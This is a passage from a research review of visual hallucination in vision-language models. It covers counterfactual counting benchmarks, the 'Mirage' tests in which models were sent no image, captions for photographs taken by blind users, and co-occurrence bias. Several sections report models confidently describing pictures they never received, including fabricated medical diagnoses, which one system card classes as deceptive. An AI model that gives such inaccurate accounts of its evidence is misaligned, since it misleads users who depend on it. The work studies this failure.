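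Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all subjects, accuracy was 100% for the original pictures and 25.11% for the edited ones. "Yes" was right for every original and wrong for every edited picture, so a tendency to say "yes" would produce the same drop as a belief that dogs have four legs. The counting questions don't have this flaw, so they are stronger evidence.

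They then removed the background, which for the photographs meant isolating the relevant object. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the usual number fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The models had evidently been relying on the familiar setting for much of the answer. By subtraction, other wrong answers rose from roughly 7% to roughly 27%, though the illusions make this sum inexact, so when the models stopped giving the expected number, they often gave a different wrong one. "Background" is a loose term here, because in a related test of the animals they cropped away the upper half of the picture, including much of the animal's body.

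By contrast, accuracy fell by 4.49 points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas" above the four-striped shoe.

The grids differ from the other pictures because models could not have learned them from the web. In each grid, the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a pattern, except in one altered cell. When the models miscounted that cell, 56.02% of their answers matched the number the pattern predicted. Models can therefore also get a detail wrong because of an expectation formed from the picture itself.

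### Newer models, and details other than number

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and tighter control. Their 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects, from giraffes to the Starbucks logo. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture, then changed how many of one part it showed while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every pair and marked where the changed part was. The counts are mostly small, and each question offers four numbers, including the true count and the usual one.

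Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors on these pictures were the usual number. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones.

The human figures slightly overstate how well one unprepared person would do. Each is a majority vote of 25 people, which removes individual mistakes. Every participant had also first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were edited, including one of a three-legged cat, so they knew what sort of picture to expect. The models had no such preparation. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were altered and to count only what was visible, their average on the edited pictures rose to just 53.8%.

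Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. For some subjects, models may also have inferred that the missing part was hidden. A dog with three visible legs may have the fourth behind the others, and this kind of inference is often right. However, the high human score suggests that there are few pictures in which the missing part looks hidden in this way.

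CDH-Bench extends the test beyond counting. Its 300 pairs of pictures are divided equally among unusual numbers, unusual relations (mice hunting cats) and unusual attributes (a blue banana). Chen and colleagues generated both pictures in each pair from closely matched prompts, so the two probably match less closely than a photograph and its edited copy would. Each pair has one yes/no question and one multiple-choice question, whose options always include the usual answer.

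Eight models from 2025 and 2026 averaged about 92% on the ordinary pictures and 75.24% on the unusual ones when the question was yes/no. With multiple choice the averages were about 93% and 66.90%. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Ordinary picture (%) | Unusual picture (%) | Errors that gave the usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.00 | 81.67 | 58.18 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.55 | 74.37 | 81.69 |
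| Kimi K2.5 | 94.00 | 64.67 | 85.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.65 | 58.86 | 73.17 |

The figures are for multiple choice, and the last column covers only the unusual pictures. Each question has three wrong options, so if errors were random, a third of them would be the usual answer.

The ordinary picture in each pair is needed both for comparison and to check for side effects. A model's expectations are usually right, and *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that weakening them everywhere can correct answers about unusual pictures but make answers about ordinary ones worse. Training a model on edited pairs carries the same risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an example. On the yes/no questions, it scored slightly higher on the unusual pictures (90.33%) than on the ordinary ones (87.67%), where it had the lowest score of the eight models. Chen and colleagues think that a cautious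 model may say "no" more often whichever picture it receives.

### Do stronger and reasoning models do better?

Newer models do somewhat better, but less reliably than their other scores suggest. On the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30.72%, well above the five earlier models. The gain was uneven, with scores of 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animal legs. Grok-4, released at about the same time, scored 17.71% overall.

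Larger models do better on edited pictures in some studies and worse in others. In BEAF, the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP had a lower TU than the 7-billion versions. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 52.56% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.94% with 72 billion. They suggest that the more a model knows, the more its knowledge can mislead it. In the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models generally did better, except in Gemma 3. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones, where the much smaller open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

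Reasoning before answering helps more consistently. Chen and colleagues compared the standard version of Qwen3-VL with the version trained to reason step by step. On the unusual pictures, averaged across the two kinds of question, the reasoning version scored 17 points higher at 2 billion parameters and about 8 points higher at each of the three larger sizes. Its best score was still only 58.41%. In CounterCount, switching reasoning on for four open models added 3.8 points. The main CounterCount figures come from models with reasoning switched off, so they may understate how well Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model in the test, perform in normal use.

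Vo and colleagues found that for o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. This is a correlation, and hard pictures may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. In one CDH-Bench transcript, a small Qwen model reasons about a six-fingered hand by listing thumb, index, middle, ring and little finger, and arrives at five. Its reasoning fails because it recites the names of fingers, which would give five for any hand.

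How a model reasons seems to matter more than how much it reasons. When o4-mini had tools for zooming and cropping, it used them on 29.66% of the questions and got 51.59% of those right, compared with 25.08% over all questions. It chose when to use them, so the comparison may overstate how much the tools help. Models trained to point at each object also did well. The two-billion-parameter Moondream counted the animals' legs correctly 74.36% of the time. Molmo-72B scored 48.90% overall and 90.11% when it pointed.

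### Odd pictures and unclear pictures

Five-legged dogs are so rare that a sensible viewer might distrust what looks like a fifth leg. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's visual evidence favours five legs over four by 100 to 1. Four legs is still about 100 times as likely, so "four" is the better answer. On this view, the model has weighed the evidence and correctly let a strong expectation outweigh it.

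The argument works only when the visual evidence is weak. Vo and colleagues report that people count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so the evidence is not weak for them. If a model's evidence from a large, clear picture is weaker than that, the weakness needs explaining. The argument also doesn't apply to the removals in BEAF, because a table without an apple is an ordinary sight.

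Flaws left by image generators, which might confuse models but not people, are unlikely to explain the failures in general, because the models also failed on flags, boards and chess pieces drawn with code. Such flaws can't be ruled out as a cause of the failures on photographic edits. Alzahrani and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic images as a limitation and explain that real photographs differing only in the number of a dog's legs are almost impossible to find.

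Ambiguity is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. On the benchmark of Vo and colleagues, people working under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%, so part of it is hard for people too. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise both earlier benchmarks for including unclear pictures or large counts. One CDH-Bench question asks about the density of a piece of foam, and the answer marked correct is "dense and heavy". A photograph can only hint at weight, so a model that answers "light and airy" has arguably made the justified inference. Such items should be classed as cases of missing evidence.

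### Miscounting or not looking

VLMs count badly even when their expectations don't mislead them, as the tests with covered objects showed. Their perfect scores on unedited animals aren't evidence that they can count well, since a model can answer "four" for a dog's legs without counting.

Alzahrani and colleagues reply that poor counting would scatter the errors over many numbers, whereas 77% of the errors they found fall on the usual one. This shows that the model falls back on an expectation, but it doesn't show that the model could have counted. A model that can't count the legs but recognises a dog would do best to answer "four", so its errors would also fall mostly on the usual number. Accuracy in CounterCount also fell from 69% when the edited picture showed two of the part in question to 20% when it showed seven or more, as one would expect if poor counting were part of the problem.

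A hint separates the two explanations better. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and told it that the animal in the next picture had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because nearly four in five answers gave some other wrong number. With the same hint, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. The usual answers had hidden o4-mini's inability to count the legs, while GPT-4.1 could often count them once it had the hint.

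The attribute questions in CDH-Bench, such as those that depend on seeing that a banana is blue, don't require counting. Averaged over the eight models, multiple-choice accuracy on the unusual pictures was about 65% for attributes, 62% for counting and 74% for relations. The usual answer made up 77% to 97% of errors on attributes, depending on the model, and every model had a larger share of these errors on attributes than on counting. Poor counting therefore can't be the whole explanation, even allowing for questions like the one about foam.

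Vo and colleagues tested whether the encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision registers an extra leg. They froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its vectors to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time. On the same task, the full model was right 49.71% of the time and called 99.43% of the five-legged animals four-legged, even though the encoder's vectors differed between the two groups.

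This result has two limitations. The five-legged pictures went through the generator one more time than the four-legged ones, so the classifier may have picked up traces of editing as well as the extra leg. The full model also did poorly at telling four plain rectangles from five, scoring 65.52% where guessing gives 50%, although the classifier scored 99.42% on them. Knowledge of animals doesn't interfere with counting rectangles, so this small model, at least, fails to use some of the available evidence even when no expectation overrides it.

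In larger models, Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly about an edited picture, it gave the changed part 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. They then raised the attention on that part in 14 models, choosing the best of 12 settings for each. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, which suggests that too little attention to the changed part causes only a small share of the errors.

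## Whether models say that they cannot see

A person who can't make out part of a photograph will often say so, for example "your thumb is over the label." This may be the most useful reply for someone who depends on the description, but the tests described so far rarely reward it, because they score a number, a choice or a caption as right or wrong.

A model needs three abilities to respond well when part of a picture is hidden. Suppose someone photographs a box of tablets with a thumb over the name. The model has to detect that the name is hidden, tell the person so they can move the thumb, and describe only what is visible, such as "a white box of tablets", without adding a likely brand. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might warn that the photograph is blurry but still name a medicine, or give a vague description without mentioning the thumb. The O-Bench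 questions about whether an object was partly hidden tested only detection.

### With no picture at all

Missing visual content should be easiest to detect when there is no picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to VLMs without any pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, they answered confidently, as if they had the picture, more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked which celestial object the picture showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and GPT-4.1 Saturn. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

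The 60% figure may be a little high because GPT-5, which judged the replies, checked only whether they mentioned that the picture was missing or expressed some uncertainty. Any reply that did neither counted as a mirage, even if it gave general advice and described nothing.

Small changes to the request greatly affected whether models said that the picture was missing. Evaluators often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves scores when there is a picture. Without a picture, the same instruction raised the rate of answering as if there were one to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat apps reported the missing picture more often than the same models did when programs called them directly, but adding a line that said one file was attached removed this advantage. The error is more excusable because the line was false, but a failed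 upload could give the model much the same input.

Such an error could do harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues again falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, including skin moles and heart traces. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model named a disease more often overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The request may partly explain this, since people who ask for a diagnosis usually have some reason to worry.

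The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar test, in which OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI classed 87% of the replies from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The company had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

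Training can therefore teach a model to report that a picture is missing, but the test was close to the training tasks, so the model may not do this on very different ones. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no proper answer, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, among other models, and they print a complete radiology report in which it described a chest X-ray as normal although it had received no image. AbstentionBench and their test used different questions and scoring methods, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

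### What scores without pictures mean

Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with the pictures left out. Across six benchmarks and four models, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual score on average. For three of the benchmarks, the published counts allow a closer look. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with pictures:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
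|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |

Random guessing would give 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two. Asadi and colleagues say that on every benchmark, every model's score without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the two specialist benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without pictures, and the pictures added 36.7 points.

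We can't tell from these scores how often a model would have said that it had no picture, because the instructions required it to select exactly one answer. The scores also don't show that models ignore the pictures they do receive. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its picture. The models scored 67% to 73% with pictures on the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions, so the pictures helped.

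On the 240 MicroVQA questions left after filtering, the models scored only 15% to 23%, about what guessing would give. This kind of filtering keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the low scores may reflect the choice of questions as much as the models' ability to read microscope images.

The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the VLMs they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

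Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse than before in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if it has a picture, and that it then uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess.

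That is possible, but this test covered only one model, and the new instruction also asked it to explain its choice, which may have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, the model scored higher when nobody told it that the picture was missing. A developer who chose between models by these scores could favour the one that describes pictures that aren't there.

### Whether the same thing happens with a picture present

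A model that can describe a missing X-ray might also describe one it has received without using the image. The reply alone wouldn't reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of it inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

To decide which replies to count as mirages, the researchers had each model answer every question with and without its picture. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, the reply with the picture counted as mirage-like. If the model admitted without the picture that it couldn't answer, the reply with the picture counted as genuine. The researchers left out unclear cases.

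They also had another model reword each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another to a genuine one, which gave them pairs with the same picture and nearly the same question. They used these pairs to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of reply apart from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text and picture. As a check, they trained another classifier on only the words of the replies. A coin toss would score 50%:

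| Benchmark | Ovis, activations (%) | Ovis, words only (%) | Qwen, activations (%) | Qwen, words only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0 | 61.9 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The activations contain some information that the words don't, most clearly for radiology. Elsewhere their advantage is sometimes only one to three points, and the activation scores are from the best of three ways of averaging the activations. Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, and reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen on the radiology questions. Some of that accuracy may result from how the labels were made, which also involved comparing the model's behaviour with and without the picture.

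Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. To see where text could be enough, they measured how much the question Q raises the probability of the correct answer a* compared with an empty prompt Q₀ that only asks "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_0)$$

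For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on the radiology questions. The negative average means that the radiology text made the right answer less likely, yet Ovis still produced mirages on those questions. This fits the idea of a false picture, but it would also fit a model that guesses badly from text, since a mirage doesn't have to be correct.

None of this shows that the same process is at work when a picture is present. If a model reports no pneumonia both with and without an X-ray, it may have guessed without the X-ray and read it when it was there, yet the labelling method would still count the reply as mirage-like. Testing this would require changing the activations and checking whether the replies change, which Ben-Levi and colleagues leave to later work. The probes also predict only whether a model's reply will resemble the one it gives without a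 picture, so they don't show that the model detects missing evidence.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

A model that detects missing information must also judge whether it matters. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this judgement in ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task had two inputs, and the model first received only one. It answered, predicted what it would answer with both, and chose whether the one it had was sufficient. Javadov et al. then supplied the missing input and compared the new answer with the prediction.

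One task was to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. In two others, on mathematical functions and on flow through networks, the text and the image contained the same information. The last used 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. The figures are medians over the ten models and the two possible missing inputs:

| Task | Predicted change of answer (%) | Actual change (%) | Said "insufficient" (%) | Changed answers flagged as "insufficient" (%) |
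|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Functions | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Network flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving scenes | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 58.6 |

The models changed their answers more often than they had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answer changed. Warnings that the evidence was insufficient were rare, but they were usually correct on the film and driving tasks. Supplying the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those cases for films and 100% for driving scenes.

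A model can change its answer even when the original evidence was sufficient. In the function and network flow tasks, each input contained everything needed, so "sufficient" was the right description, and the answers changed because the models read one form better than the other. The film task counted adding a single genre as a change, but under a looser rule that accepted largely overlapping lists, the median rate of change was still 62.9%.

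The prompt probably encouraged overconfidence too. It included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate.

Models given both inputs also overestimated how often one alone would be enough. On the film task, they predicted for 48.8% of items that the plot summary alone would have given the same answer and the poster alone would not. When they received each input alone, this was true of 25.5%. They were better at identifying where the evidence was. In the driving scenes, when a model credited one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time.

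In these tests, entire inputs were missing, and the prediction question revealed this. A thumb covering a label is harder to handle, because the model has to notice that something is hidden as well as judge how much it matters.

### Photographs taken by blind and low-vision people

Everyday photographs have gaps of this kind, and the people who most need the description are often unable to check it. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, collected 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people, of which 1,130 were of low quality. Four VLMs captioned them. The researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand and accepted one only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, with no serious errors. The percentages of correct captions were:

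| Defect | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Obstruction or bad lighting only | 12 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
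| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

The results put obstructed pictures in the same row as pictures that were too dark or too bright, and that row has only 12 photographs. In the whole collection, only 14 photographs had an obstruction that at least four of five crowdworkers reported, so the high scores in that row are weak evidence about covered labels. The closest well-tested case is bad framing, which often cuts off part of the product.

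Garg and colleagues left out photographs in which they couldn't identify the product themselves. The remaining pictures showed enough for a sighted person to identify the product, so a wrong caption usually means that the model failed to draw a conclusion that the picture supported.

One photograph shows a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name mostly out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. None mentioned that the name was cut off, but the prompt instructed them not to mention blur or partly visible objects. The study therefore can't show whether these models would report when they can't see something.

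The scoring also gave models no credit for saying that they couldn't see something. For a blurred yogurt lid, GPT-4.1 wrongly described an aluminium can, but added that the brand and variety were "not identifiable from visible features." The other three models named Godiva chocolate, Dr Pepper and Eight O'Clock Coffee. All four captions counted as incorrect, although only GPT-4.1's didn't name a false brand.

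Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI tools to describe images. They most wanted accurate detail, especially brands, varieties and ingredients. They rated how often they got flawed captions on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that left out critical information scored 3.82, partly correct captions 3.32 and completely made-up captions 2.66. A model that omitted every uncertain detail would therefore make the most common of these problems more frequent.

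But wrong details can do more harm and are harder to notice. One person's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More than half of those surveyed said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

They also needed to know what was wrong with a photograph. Two thirds said taking a good one was the hardest part of the process. Even when the app told them a photograph wasn't good enough, only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why. One said of the developers' warnings, "you have to tell someone how to fix it." Others asked for guidance on framing and lighting before they took the picture.

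Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention, in which a caption keeps the details that are probably right and leaves out the doubtful ones. For the canned pears, it might say "a can of fruit; I can't read which kind." How sure the model should be before it names the fruit depends on the cost of an error. If a correct detail is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs c and leaving it out is worth 0, then naming it is better on average when the probability p that it is correct satisfies

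$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should name the detail when it is more than 50% sure if c = 1, which might suit a yogurt flavour, and more than 99% sure if c = 99, which might suit an allergy. A test that marks an omission and an error as equally wrong sets c to zero, so the best strategy is always to guess. The rule also requires the model's probabilities to match how often it is right, and telling it to abstain doesn't make them match. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work on questions about similarly poor photographs, in which the best prompt for abstaining was only 78% accurate.

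## How learned associations become guesses, and what happens when they shift

A model deciding whether to name a doubtful detail needs to estimate how likely the detail is. When the pixels that would show it are hidden, the model bases its estimate on the rest of the scene and on learned associations, which are patterns in the training data, such as rivers appearing with people. An estimate can be accurate for the training pictures but badly wrong for later ones if different things appear together in the two sets. This difference is called an association shift.

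### Separating lost evidence from a shift

Suppose 80% of the training pictures with a river also show a man. In a new river picture, a mask covers the only place where a man could be. The river is still visible, so a model that has learned its training data well gives "man" a probability of 80%. If it picks the more probable answer, it says there is a man. That answer counts as right if there is a man behind the mask.

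If men also appear in 80% of the new river scenes, the model is wrong one time in five. If they appear in only 20%, it is wrong four times in five. A second model that somehow knows the true rate in the new pictures helps to show where these errors come from:

| | Clear picture | Masked, men in 80% of scenes | Masked, men in 20% of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learned "80%" | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 80% wrong |
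| Model that knows the true rate | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 20% wrong |

Even the second model is wrong about a fifth of the masked pictures, because nobody can tell from the river alone which scenes are the exceptions. Those 20 points are the cost of lost evidence. The other 60 points in the last column are the cost of the shift. More generally, if a share q of the new scenes contains a man, a model that always answers "man" has an error of 1 − q, which splits into the same two parts:

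$$1-q = \underbrace{\min(q,\,1-q)}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{\max(0,\,1-2q)}_{\text{shift}}$$

The shift term is zero until q falls below one half. If the share of scenes with a man dropped from 80% to 60%, the error would double from 20% to 40%, but a model fitted to the new rate would still answer "man" and make the same mistakes.

The shift causes no errors on the clear pictures, so an outdated association can go unnoticed until something hides the evidence. Most real pictures are between clear and fully masked, and for these, as with the five-legged dogs, the answer depends on how the visible evidence compares with the expectation. Here the expectation is 4 to 1 for a man, so if an empty bank beside the mask favours "no man" by only 3 to 1, the model still mentions a man.

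The result also depends on how the model picks its words and how the tester scores them. If the model sampled its words, it would write "man" only 80% of the time, and its error would rise from 32% to 68% instead of from 20% to 80%. Under the visible-only standard, naming a man behind a mask is always wrong, so the shift doesn't change the score.

### Habits of language and objects that appear together

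Researchers suspected captioning models of this kind of guessing well before today's VLMs. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the errors of captioning models with the predictions of a language model that predicted each word from the previous words alone and an image classifier that predicted objects from the picture alone. One captioning model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. "Fork" was the language model's top prediction for that position, while the classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

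When components were removed one at a time from a captioner called TopDown, the versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that agreed with the language model, while those that hallucinated less tended to make errors that agreed with the classifier. In a simpler captioner, errors moved from the first pattern towards the second during training, which suggests that these models learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

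Agreement with the classifier doesn't prove that a captioner detected an object in the image, though, because a classifier can also learn that plates come with forks. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioners' false objects were associated with both words and scenes. The word "sitting" often came before a dining table that wasn't in the picture, and captions for pictures of cats tended to mention laptops that weren't there.

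To see what happens when associations change, Rohrbach and colleagues used a split of MSCOCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose by about a third in three of the four models they retrained on it, from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown, from 10.8% to 14.1% for a second model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a third. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% in the fourth, Neural Baby Talk, but that model relied on an object detector that had trained on some of the test pictures, and the researchers say the comparison isn't completely fair. The new split also changed which pictures the models trained on, so the changed associations may not explain the whole rise in the other three.

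Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, named co-occurrence as the main cause of hallucinated objects. Their title comes from a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock, in which one captioning model reported a surfboard and another a frisbee. They reasoned that a model would hallucinate less if every pair of objects appeared together about equally often in training.

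To get closer to that, they gave two captioners a list of the objects in each picture as an extra input. They then swapped objects in both the list and the caption, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". The most effective version kept a running count of pairs and favoured the rare ones. These are the percentages of captions that named an absent object:

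| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| With the object list | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| With the object list and evened-out pairs | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Evening out the pairs removed a further 0.5 and 0.9 points, differences that could plausibly be due to chance with 5,000 test pictures. The gains were clearer when Biten and colleagues replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of objects. UpDown's rate fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, and AoA's fell from 4.4% to 2.7%.

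However, a perfect list favours a model that relies on the list, and the training encouraged this reliance. The swaps changed the caption and the list but not the picture, so a model could get "fork" right only by using the list. When Biten and colleagues withheld the visual input, UpDown trained with the list hallucinated in 35.8% of captions, compared with 20.2% for the version trained on evened-out pairs. They acknowledge that their training reduces dependence on the picture. Their results are therefore weak evidence that breaking up co-occurrence makes a model attend more closely to the picture.

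The better evidence that co-occurrence has an effect comes from the two unmodified captioners. About 24% of the test pictures contained a pair of objects that appeared together fewer than 200 times in the dataset. On these pictures, the share of captions that named an absent object was about two percentage points higher than it was overall.

### A score for co-occurrence

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took up the question for VLMs. They defined a co-occurrence score for a description s. Call the objects in it o₁, o₂ and so on, with the n_h hallucinated ones first and the n_r real ones after them, and let S(o) be the set of descriptions in the data that mention object o:

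$$\text{CoScore}_s = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\;\sum_{\substack{j=1\\ o_j\neq o_i}}^{n_h+n_r} \frac{|S(o_i)\cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)|+|S(o_j)|}$$

Each fraction measures how often a hallucinated object appears with one of the other objects in the description. Suppose that 4,000 descriptions mention a man, 1,000 mention a river and 800 mention both. The fraction is 800/(4,000 + 1,000), or 0.16. If 1,000 descriptions mention a bench, 600 of them with a man, the fraction for that pair is 0.12. A caption that hallucinates a man and correctly mentions a river and a bench scores 0.28, the sum of the two fractions. Each fraction can be at most 0.5, which occurs when the two objects always appear together.

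Zhou and colleagues applied the score to descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO pictures by the VLM MiniGPT-4. Descriptions with hallucinations tended to score higher, which they take as a sign that co-occurrence and hallucination are related. But the first sum in the formula includes only hallucinated objects, so as written, any description without hallucinations scores zero. A description with hallucinations would score higher even if the false objects were only weakly associated with the real ones. The score also grows with the number of objects in a description, and longer descriptions leave more room for errors. A fairer test would compare the false objects a model names with equally common absent objects that it doesn't name.

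Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof, for a simplified model with two objects, that lowering the share of training examples in which both appear lowers the test error. But the last step of the proof contradicts their printed formula, in which the error shrinks as this share grows. With the signal and noise terms both set to one, for example, the error is about 38% when the share is 0.2 and 33% when it is 0.5. The claim that co-occurrence is a cause therefore has to rest on experiments.

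They also found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. In the shorter captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied, the false object was on average the sixth word of nine. This fits the idea that the prefix, which grows with the caption, helps cause false words. The same pattern would appear if models simply named the clearest objects first and the doubtful ones last.

### Misleading cues in the scene

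A more direct test keeps the question fixed and changes the surroundings. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for surroundings that mislead a model. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near it, such as a road. For each of these cues, a detection program then ranks photographs by how clearly the cue is visible. The VLM receives the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, with three wordings of a question like "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?"

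When none of the photographs contains the object, every "yes" is a hallucination. These are the percentages of "yes" answers, averaged over 77 kinds of object in MSCOCO and 100 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Model | MSCOCO, with cue | MSCOCO, without | Ratio | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
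| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 6.8 | 0.3 | 23 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 18 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 26 |

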